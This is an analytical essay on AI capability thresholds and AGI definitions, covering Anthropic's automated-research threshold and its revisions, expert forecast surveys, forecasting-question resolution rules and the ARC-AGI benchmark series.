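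Anthropic's August risk report included a more specific test called CoBench, which measures how often a model finds the underlying cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives the scores as 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

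CoBench defines "fully substitute" as a score of 85%, which replaces "all" with "most". A model could reach that score and still fail at the problems that only the most senior researchers can solve. The score may also understate what models can do, because Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably. If it had removed 40% of the original problems for this reason, a model that could solve all of those and 62.8% of the rest would have solved about 78% of the original set. Mythos 5 also scored lower than the older Mythos Preview, so the distance to 85% is a poor guide to how soon a model might reach that threshold.

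The threshold can also be met by a doubled pace of progress, and this was a much closer call. In August Anthropic reported that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

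A gap of 0.03 means little here. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. After reading that assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the redacted information could have helped other developers move faster.

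On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its investor prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the declaration is about where the company's research is heading.

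Anthropic still did not think any model was close to being able to "fully substitute" for its entire research staff. It declared the threshold met only because the policy also contained a condition about the pace of progress.

### Alarms that come too early or too late

Acting before there is proof makes sense when a mistake in one direction would be much worse than a mistake in the other. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards cost C, that releasing a dangerous model without them would cost L, and that the safeguards would prevent the whole of that loss. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the safeguards are worth having when:

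p > C / (C + L)

If the loss would be 99 times the cost of the safeguards, a company should apply them once the probability of that loss exceeds 1%. It would then rightly apply safeguards to many models that turn out to be harmless.

Frequent false alarms also cause problems. If every strong model is labeled "cannot rule out", the label no longer identifies the models that need the most attention. Safeguards also block some legitimate work, for example in biology, and a company that has seen several false alarms may take the next alarm less seriously.

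Waiting for proof avoids this but may delay action until the harm has begun. Evidence of faster AI progress arrives especially late, because a new model's scores reveal the acceleration only after the research that produced the model is over. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. This delay is a good reason to let expectations count. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test score, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

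Anthropic treats the doubling as an early warning. In its August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Anthropic most wanted to detect self-reinforcing AI research that would produce a gain of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. The 81-fold gain in the policy's example is much smaller. The warning could still come late if progress went from doubled to explosive within a few months.

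A threshold is also useful only if crossing it leads to action. When its models meet its automated-research threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish reports that outsiders review. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including a strong argument that even malicious insiders could not use the models to cause a catastrophe, but it does not commit to meeting that standard alone. OpenAI's Critical level formally requires more, since it applies to models still in development. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has never defined which safeguards would be good enough at that level. The essay also notes that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement,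 so OpenAI alone judged whether the model had crossed that threshold.

### Correction or retreat

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for AI research several times, and Anthropic publishes a reason with each change:

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and operate independently now leads to more tests, not automatically to stronger safeguards; new threshold for significantly advancing AI development | At the levels first considered, the ability to self-copy would not require ASL-3 |
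| 2.1, March 2025 | Separate thresholds for fully automating entry-level research and for dramatically accelerating progress | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Doubling" means the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity | Readers could take the earlier wording either way |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it would be far slower without AI | The threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement |

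Some of these changes are plainly corrections. The ambiguity that Anthropic removed in April 2026 was real, because doubling researchers' productivity need not double the pace of progress. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for computers to finish experiments, working twice as fast in the other half shortens the project by only a quarter. The 2024 and 2025 revisions also added thresholds, which a company that only wanted to escape its commitments would have been unlikely to do.

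The July change is more debatable. Suppose AI progress used to bring a ninefold gain each year, but easy improvements have run out and people alone would now achieve only a threefold gain. If AI tools bring the total back to ninefold, they have doubled the pace, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains. This does not meet the threshold under the July wording, because the overall pace has not changed. Anthropic argues that such a trend might well continue steadily instead of accelerating. The counterargument is that the models would be just as capable either way. If the other causes of the slowdown went away, for instance if the company bought many more chips, progress could speed up abruptly without earlier warning.

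The timing also gives reason for suspicion, because the new wording took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the date for which METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. The policy also no longer includes the threshold for fully automating entry-level research, which Anthropic had found increasingly difficult to rule out in February. The corresponding condition is now that models could replace the entire research staff, which is much harder to meet. Anthropic notes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

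Anthropic's descriptions of the changes have not always matched. On its website, it wrote that neither April update significantly changed the substance of the policy. In the policy's changelog, it also played down the updates but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to how it applied the automated-research threshold.

Mowshowitz expects companies to change or ignore a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act when a model seems dangerous without technically crossing it. He accepts that good evidence can justify loosening a threshold, but thinks the standard for changing it should be much higher when a model is about to cross it. Otherwise a company hurrying to release a model will find it easy to persuade itself that the old threshold was wrong.

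Anthropic's November declaration counts against the most cynical view, that companies will always move a threshold before they reach it. Only four months after rewording the threshold in July, Anthropic declared that it had been met, in a document for investors, where the news was inconvenient.

Companies can also change what they promise to do at a threshold. Anthropic had committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, accepts part of this reasoning. GovAI thinks it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company will not follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken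 theirs.

OpenAI has faced similar criticism. In April 2025 it stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk and kept only High and Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). It also stopped tracking persuasion as a main area of risk. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the company had downgraded important risks and that its list of changes was incomplete. Dropping the lower levels is defensible because they triggered few safeguards, but those levels had let outsiders see when a model was approaching High.

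A company that rewords a capability threshold could judge its current models under both the old and new wording and publish both verdicts. This would show whether the change let a particular model avoid safeguards, which publishing the reason for the change does not. If the verdicts were the same, the rewording would have made no immediate difference. If only the old wording would have triggered safeguards, the company would have to defend the change with that consequence disclosed. Anthropic's changelog explains its revisions but contains no such comparison.

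## Forecasts of the date when machines can do everything

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about when machines will outperform people at everything. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* reports the latest results, from 2024. The previous survey, in October 2023, was larger, with 2,778 respondents, and its results show how much a forecast can depend on how the endpoint is worded.

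In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the same standard to every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 15% took part, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. The HLMI forecast combines answers from 1,714 people, and the FAOL forecast combines answers from 774. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

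Half of the respondents estimated the probability of reaching the endpoint within each of three set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for that probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible type of probability curve, to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

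The choice of format made a large difference. For HLMI, people who received periods put the 50% date 34 years away, while people who received probabilities put it 17 years away. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which used the same type of curve, points out that it always reaches 100% eventually. The curve therefore cannot represent the view that the endpoint may never arrive, which is a reasonable view about "every task".

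### Two dates for nearly the same thing

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, or very soon after it if combining tasks into a job adds some difficulty. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know the cause, but they suggest several possible causes.

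Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so the FAOL dates may include some chance of war or collapse. Including that chance could delay a 50% date by decades, but it should have much less effect on a 10% date. Suppose respondents saw a 40% chance of a disaster that would permanently stop AI progress. An overall chance of 10% would then require a chance of about 17% if science continued. The HLMI forecast reaches 17% in about 2030, while the FAOL forecast doesn't reach 10% until 2037.

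Physical work does not seem to be the main reason for the late dates, although respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including it. When Grace and colleagues asked the FAOL group to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, then healthcare, management and the arts. If physical work were the main reason, we would expect more respondents to have named occupations such as builder or plumber.

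Some respondents may also have read FAOL as requiring employers to adopt the machines, although the question said otherwise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field by specialists, misdescribes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". Researchers spending a quarter of an hour on a survey could make the same mistake.

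The order of the questions may be the main reason respondents gave later dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Before the FAOL question, respondents gave dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then an occupation they thought would be among the last. This may have reminded them that FAOL cannot arrive before the last occupation is automated. The HLMI group was not given this reminder.

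There is some evidence that people don't think about the hardest cases unless prompted. The survey also asked about 39 specific tasks, including solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The 50% date for that task was 27 years away, but the 50% date for all tasks was only 24 years away. These forecasts are inconsistent, because machines can't master every task before they master one of them. Mathematicians sometimes solve long-standing problems, so this is arguably a task that human workers do, though a defender could reply that a problem no human has solved doesn't count.

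These discrepancies get little attention because people usually quote only one of the dates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that HLMI results "have been far more widely reported" than FAOL results. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), which announced the previous wave, acknowledges that its headline figure was biased because it left out the FAOL answers. Readers who see only the 2047 forecast for human-level AI will not learn that a random sample of the same researchers gave 2116 for almost the same endpoint.

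### Waiting for the last task

Machines can do "all tasks" only once they can do the last one, which can be far later than when they can do most of them.

Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and machines have a 50% chance of mastering each one within ten years, independently of the others. If they haven't mastered a task by then, they have a 50% chance of mastering it in the next ten years, and so on. The time to master a task follows an exponential distribution, and the probability that machines still can't do it after t years is 2^(−t/10).

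After ten years, machines will have mastered about half of the tasks. They reach 90% when:

2^(−t/10) = 0.1, so t ≈ 33 years

They have a 50% chance of having mastered all 1,000 when:

(1 − 2^(−t/10))^1,000 = 0.5, so t ≈ 105 years

The last 100 tasks therefore take more than twice as long as the first 900. The 50% date for all tasks also depends on the length of the list. It is about 72 years away with 100 tasks and about 138 years away with 10,000.

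A small change in expectations about each task also has a large effect on the date for all of them. If the median for each task falls from ten years to nine, the date for all 1,000 comes forward by more than ten years, from about 105 years to 94. Similarly, in actual surveys between 2022 and 2023, the 50% dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, while the HLMI date moved earlier by 13 years. Respondents probably weren't making this calculation, since their date for every task was earlier than their date for one hard task, but it shows why a date for "all" can change so much when opinions about particular tasks have barely changed.

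Real tasks are not independent. If one breakthrough made every task feasible at once, the date for all of them would be the date for any one. In a less extreme case, all tasks might depend on a shared breakthrough with a median of nine years, after which each task has its own delay with a median of one year. A typical task would still take about ten years, but the 50% date for all 1,000 would be only about 20 years away.

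Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this kind of shared progress in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI models' performance on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. The models improved broadly and continuously, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, their success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

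If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect models to complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030, at a quality that is just good enough. This forecast makes the 105-year figure look much too pessimistic for office work. The forecast is much weaker evidence about "every task", because they studied only tasks that language models could attempt. Wiring a house, for example, might depend on advances in robotics that have little to do with progress on text.

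The gap between the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is a separate puzzle, because HLMI covers all tasks and FAOL covers all occupations. Machines can't take over the last occupation until they can do its hardest task, so both dates depend on nearly the same final task.

### More than 90%

If respondents reasoned this way, changing "every task" to "90% of tasks" would make their forecasts much earlier. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked about machines that could do "almost all tasks (>90% of all tasks)" of economic relevance better than the median person paid to do them. They also dropped the requirement that machines be cheaper. All of these changes made the endpoint easier to reach.

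The forecasts hardly changed from the 2016 survey, which had asked about every task. The 289 researchers who answered the later survey gave a 50% date of 2060. Zhang and colleagues got 2058 when they recalculated the 2016 results by the same method.

One explanation is that researchers had become more pessimistic in the meantime, which would have hidden the effect of the easier wording. Zhang and colleagues checked this by asking people from the 2016 survey the original "every task" question again. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. In 2019, the group asked about every task therefore gave a date 16 years later than the group asked about more than 90% of tasks. An easier definition should produce an earlier date, as it did here, but 49 people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the change in their forecasts was not statistically significant.

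Many respondents may also imagine much the same machine however the question is worded. The question's format had a clearer effect than its quantifier. People who received fixed probabilities gave dates 57% sooner than people who received fixed periods, although both groups were asked for the same information.

A more recent definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of prediction. In the survey wave described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

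This definition allows a system to fail at some tasks in each occupation, but the system must still be able to do a large enough share of the tasks in every occupation. A system that could do 99% of the tasks in every occupation except one, and 85% in that one, would not qualify.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts' forecasts together imply only about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (80% × 50%), so 2050 is not the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not.

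Forecasts are much easier to check when people make them about their own jobs. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) asked US workers and Anthropic's staff how much of their current work AI would be able to do by 2030. Over half the staff expected at least 80%, compared with 5% of US workers. Each respondent knows what their work consisted of in 2026 and can compare it with what AI can do in 2030. They might disagree about how to count the tasks, but they won't have to consider every task in the world.

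### Milestones that arrive on a date

A forecast about one task can turn out right or wrong on a particular day. Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, solving a Millennium Prize problem had the latest date for a 50% chance of AI success, around 2050. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve such a problem by 2040. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours (Live Science, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, September 2026).

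One early success doesn't prove that the 2023 forecast was unreasonable, because an event with a median forecast of 27 years will sometimes happen within three. If the waiting time follows an exponential distribution, the chance is about 7%. But the success is already some evidence, even before the other 38 tasks are resolved, and enough results of this kind would show whether the respondents were generally too cautious.

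Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems. The problems change over time, so later sets could be harder, but the experts had expected slower progress.

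The LEAP panel did better on another short-term question, which concerned time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the best time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year, on software tasks chosen by the evaluator METR. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was close to the forecast but came more than seven months before the end of the year.

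### Rules for deciding the answer

Forecasting sites can't leave a question as vague as "When will AGI arrive?" because they eventually have to decide who was right. They use resolution criteria, the written rules that determine whether a question came out yes or no. On the site Metaculus, Matthew Barnett wrote an influential question about the first general AI system that replaced "every task" with four tests for a single system:

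- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges converse with the system and with people and try to identify the machine
- assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, when given suitable robotic equipment
- average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the programming benchmark APPS on its first attempt

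The system still has to pass all four tests, but "all" here refers to a short, closed list. A later bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage also uses a closed list, but requires only eight of its ten tasks. Observers can also track progress on each part. For example, OpenAI's o1 model exceeded the required 90% average on MMLU in 2024, though this did not settle whether it reached 75% in every subject or could pass the model car test.

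Requiring a minimum score in every subject brings back a small version of the original problem. If the answer key for one subject contained enough mistakes, a system that knew the subject perfectly could score below 75%, and the question would stay open.

A later question, which Barnett considered a clearer definition of AGI, required only the conversation test, with much more detailed rules. The test must last at least two hours, and both the judges and the people competing with the AI must have an expert understanding of how AI systems fail. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of those people. With ten human competitors, for example, at least half of the judges would each have to rate the AI as more human than at least two of the competitors.

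Under this definition, AGI has been achieved if at least one AI has passed one such test. A single credible report can establish this, although the administrators still have to judge whether the test was well designed. However, a system could pass the test and still be unable to drive a nail.

When a forecasting question requires a specific test, the answer also depends on whether anyone organises that test. If nobody does, the question stays open even if every leading model could pass. A Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI had a related problem. One of its criteria referred to the silver award of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest last held in 2019. Forecasters then had to predict both what AI could do and how administrators would interpret the reference to a discontinued contest.

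The LEAP panel avoids fixed tests by asking whether more than half of its members will agree that AGI exists. This always produces an answer, and people can take new evidence into account. But the forecast is about future opinion, and people in the field already disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Members also need to have the same definition in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the detailed definition in its main text, but a footnote to "AGI timelines" describes a system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The footnote's definition raises the standard from the 90th percentile to the best human, and no longer requires success in every occupation.

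Readers can also misunderstand forecasts about opinion. LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer among experts was 23%. That figure is a predicted share of panelists, not the probability of rapid progress. An expert could answer 23% while being certain that most of the panel would not choose "rapid". According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute changed its report to describe the result as a share of panelists after critics pointed out the problem.

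### Which forecasts anyone can score

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

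Todd could score these forecasts because each had a number, a date and a published result, but nobody can yet score a forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 in the same way. The forecasters' record of expecting too little on benchmarks is a reason to take earlier HLMI dates more seriously. It does not show that their HLMI forecasts are wrong, because revenue and mathematics scores can rise quickly while machines still cannot do some other task.

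People's long-term views don't seem to predict their short-term accuracy very well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when machines will be able to do the hardest tasks.

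80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five groups of experts and found that every group had moved its dates earlier in recent years, but that no group's forecasts seemed especially reliable. The groups are hard to compare because they often forecast different things. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, prediction markets and models based on computing power give central dates in the 2030s, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey. Some of that difference may be real disagreement, but some may arise because a list of tests is easier to complete than "every task".

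AI Impacts recommends treating its survey results as rough estimates. It defends asking for them because governments have to make decisions that depend on some guess about the future. Even a rough guess about when machines will be able to do "every task" may help a government that wants to know whether researchers expect this to take years or centuries.

The wording also affects which forecasters will look accurate. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. At the end of 2027 or any later year, a single task that people still do better or more cheaply will show that HLMI has not arrived. A strict judge would therefore keep rating the latest forecasts as the most accurate, even if machines already did nearly all of the world's work.

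## How endpoints shift as systems improve

People judging in 2047 whether machines can do "every task" may apply a different standard than people would have in 2023, even if the definition's wording hasn't changed. The word "every" lets them think of new tasks, compare the machine with more capable people, or ignore tasks that machines mastered long ago. They can also become more lenient by deciding that some awkward task never belonged on the list.

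### Tests that stop counting

The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. In the September 2026 Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after every advance, such as programs beating people at chess and Go, to keep the two apart.

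Chess is the classic example of a shifting endpoint. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and hardly anybody concluded that it was as intelligent as Kasparov. A sceptic who had said in 1990 that an intelligent machine must do everything intelligent people do, including playing championship chess, could keep the same definition after the match and emphasise the other tasks instead.

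The sceptic would have had a good reason to drop chess as a test. Chess had seemed a sign of general ability because people who play it brilliantly can nearly always do many other things, such as follow a conversation. Deep Blue could do none of them, so its victory was evidence that chess has little construct validity when the player is a machine, meaning that it is a poor measure of the ability it is said to measure. But the victory also gave people who disliked the idea of an intelligent machine a motive to drop the test.

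Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950 as a criterion of machine intelligence, but more recently it too has stopped serving as an endpoint. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, the interviewer said that AI had obviously passed the test long ago and suggested that AGI had more to do with whether a system keeps learning, an idea the interviewer also credited to Turing. In Brockman's account of the 1950 paper, however, Turing suggested building a machine that learns as a way to pass the test, not as a further condition for machines that had already passed it.

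### Abler people and new jobs

The people AI is compared with can change too. Müller and Bostrom used a "typical human", Levels of AGI used skilled adults, and the LEAP panel's footnote used "the top human performance". These changes are visible because each source states its standard. With a phrase such as "the cognitive tasks that people can typically do", a reader can make the same change without altering the wording.

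Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence. Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than we are, have read far less and learn much better. A system that only matched human intelligence would not meet the last condition, which requires it to be better than people.

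Ben Goertzel has a less demanding complaint about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. He finds that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. But Goertzel is a longtime AI researcher, and "people" also includes those who have never written a program, who would find plenty of things that Astra can do and they can't. The definition in his 2007 book, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, doesn't mention creativity, although solving new problems may require some.

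The comparison can also become easier, as it did when Burnell and colleagues replaced skilled adults with a representative sample.

Meanwhile the list of tasks grows, partly because of AI itself. Brockman told Stratechery that coding had changed enormously within a year. He said software engineers no longer need to know where the semicolons go and are becoming managers who give AI agents a vision, judgement and feedback. A 2023 list of a programmer's tasks would probably have left out supervising a team of agents, which the same phrase, "all software work", includes in 2026.

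When AI changes what work people do, it can greatly affect whether a system meets a definition such as the one in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work". Suppose programmers spend 80% of their week writing code and 20% deciding what to build. If AI takes over all the coding, they spend the whole week deciding what to build. The AI can do 80% of the work in their old week but none of the work in their new one, so whether it meets the definition depends on which week the judge uses.

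### When the judge has a stake

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has announced the arrival of AGI twice, first in March 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). According to R&D World, Huang's working definition was an AI agent that makes a billion-dollar app that is briefly popular and then fades. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

Under that definition, one lucky product is enough, so an endpoint that many people take to mean all tasks now requires only some. Because the name stayed the same, a listener who heard only "We've achieved AGI" could not have known how little Huang was claiming.

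In September Huang posted that AGI "has arrived", this time with GPT-6 Astra and without defining the term. Fortune (2026) reports that he mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used in training, after deleting a post that put the number at 300,000. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He does, since Nvidia sells the chips. That is a reason to ask him for a definition, but it doesn't make the claim false.

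Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it. One of their examples is a profit target in an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. The other side has incentives too. A critic who has predicted failure for years would be reluctant to announce success, and an organisation that designs tests for AI to fail needs some failures to continue operating.

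### From coloured grids to games without rules

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are a clear example of new tasks replacing old ones that machines have learned to do. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first version in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how many it already has. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules involve only basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry, so knowing many facts is little help.

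Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks and offers prizes for solving them. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes all three versions. The second kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, so a typical task took people about 300 seconds instead of 30. The third consists of simple games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with how many people take, which penalises systems that try everything at random.

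| Version | What it tests | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Finding a rule from a few examples | About 20%, by the winner of a 2020 contest | 87.5%, by OpenAI's o3 in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Combining several rules | 24%, by the winner of the 2025 contest | 92.5%, by GPT-5.6 in July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learning an unfamiliar game | 0.26%, by frontier AI at launch | 62.7% or 99.9%, by GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, depending on the harness |

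These scores are only roughly comparable because they come from different test sets and budgets. For example, o3 used 172 times as much computation to score 87.5% as it used to score 75.7%. But systems reached high scores faster on each new version, taking about five years on the first, about 16 months on the second and less than six months on the third. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave the launch score in March. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 0.5% for both models, and four months later Astra had a nearly perfect score.

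*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmarks, describes each new version as a response to limitations revealed by progress on the previous one. One limitation was that models had probably trained on many similar puzzles. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3, while reasoning about a grid of numbers, correctly took 3 to mean green and 6 to mean magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours. A system that has practised on thousands of such puzzles can score highly without being good at learning anything new, so this was a sound reason to design a different test.

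The AI effect also appeared soon after o3's high score on ARC-AGI. A month later, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence: OpenAI's o3 Is Not AGI* (2025) considered whether the score showed that o3 was intelligent or that ARC-AGI was a poor measure of intelligence, and proposed another benchmark.

Chollet agreed with that verdict. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he called the result a genuine breakthrough but pointed out that the foundation had said dozens of times that year, before o3's result, that ARC-AGI was not an "acid test" for AGI. The benchmark's second version had been in preparation since 2022, and work on the third had already begun.

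The foundation calls the gap between current AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target", but the gap can change while the endpoint stays fixed. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A new benchmark that reveals a remaining weakness does not change this definition. However, "any skill" is as open-ended as "every task", so there can always be another benchmark.

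### When nobody can think of a harder test

Chollet also described how the series would end, writing in the same post about o3 that we will know AGI is here when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI".

This is a claim about all test designers, including future ones. No matter how many designers fail, the next one might have a better idea.

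The criterion has two advantages over "every task". It names ordinary people as the comparison group, so nobody can switch to experts without visibly changing the criterion. It also covers only tasks that people find easy, and testers can check whether a task is easy by paying members of the public to try it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of this kind with 458 participants.

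Even so, "easy for regular humans" can be misleading. In trials of ARC-AGI-2, every task was solved by at least two people, but the average person scored 60%. "People can solve all of these tasks" is therefore true of people as a group, but not of the average person. An AI system that scored 80% would beat the average person and still look inferior to "humans", whose combined score is 100%.

The criterion also depends on how hard the designers search for tasks that the system fails. Suppose an AI system fails only one in 10,000 of the tasks that people find easy. A team that tries 30,000 such tasks at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, and it can then build a benchmark from similar tasks. The system might score close to zero on this benchmark even though it can do 99.99% of easy tasks.

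A low score on a new version of ARC-AGI is therefore good evidence that AI has not reached the endpoint, but poor evidence of how far away it is. Anyone who concluded from the 0.26% score in March 2026 that AI had nearly all the progress still to make would have been badly surprised in September.

Chollet's criterion would become testable if somebody named the designers and set a deadline. For example, the foundation could give 20 designers a year to produce 100 tasks that at least 90% of ordinary people solve and the best AI system mostly fails. If they couldn't, the test would have a clear result by a known date. That result would be much weaker than showing that such tasks are impossible to create, since a twenty-first designer might have succeeded.

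### September 2026

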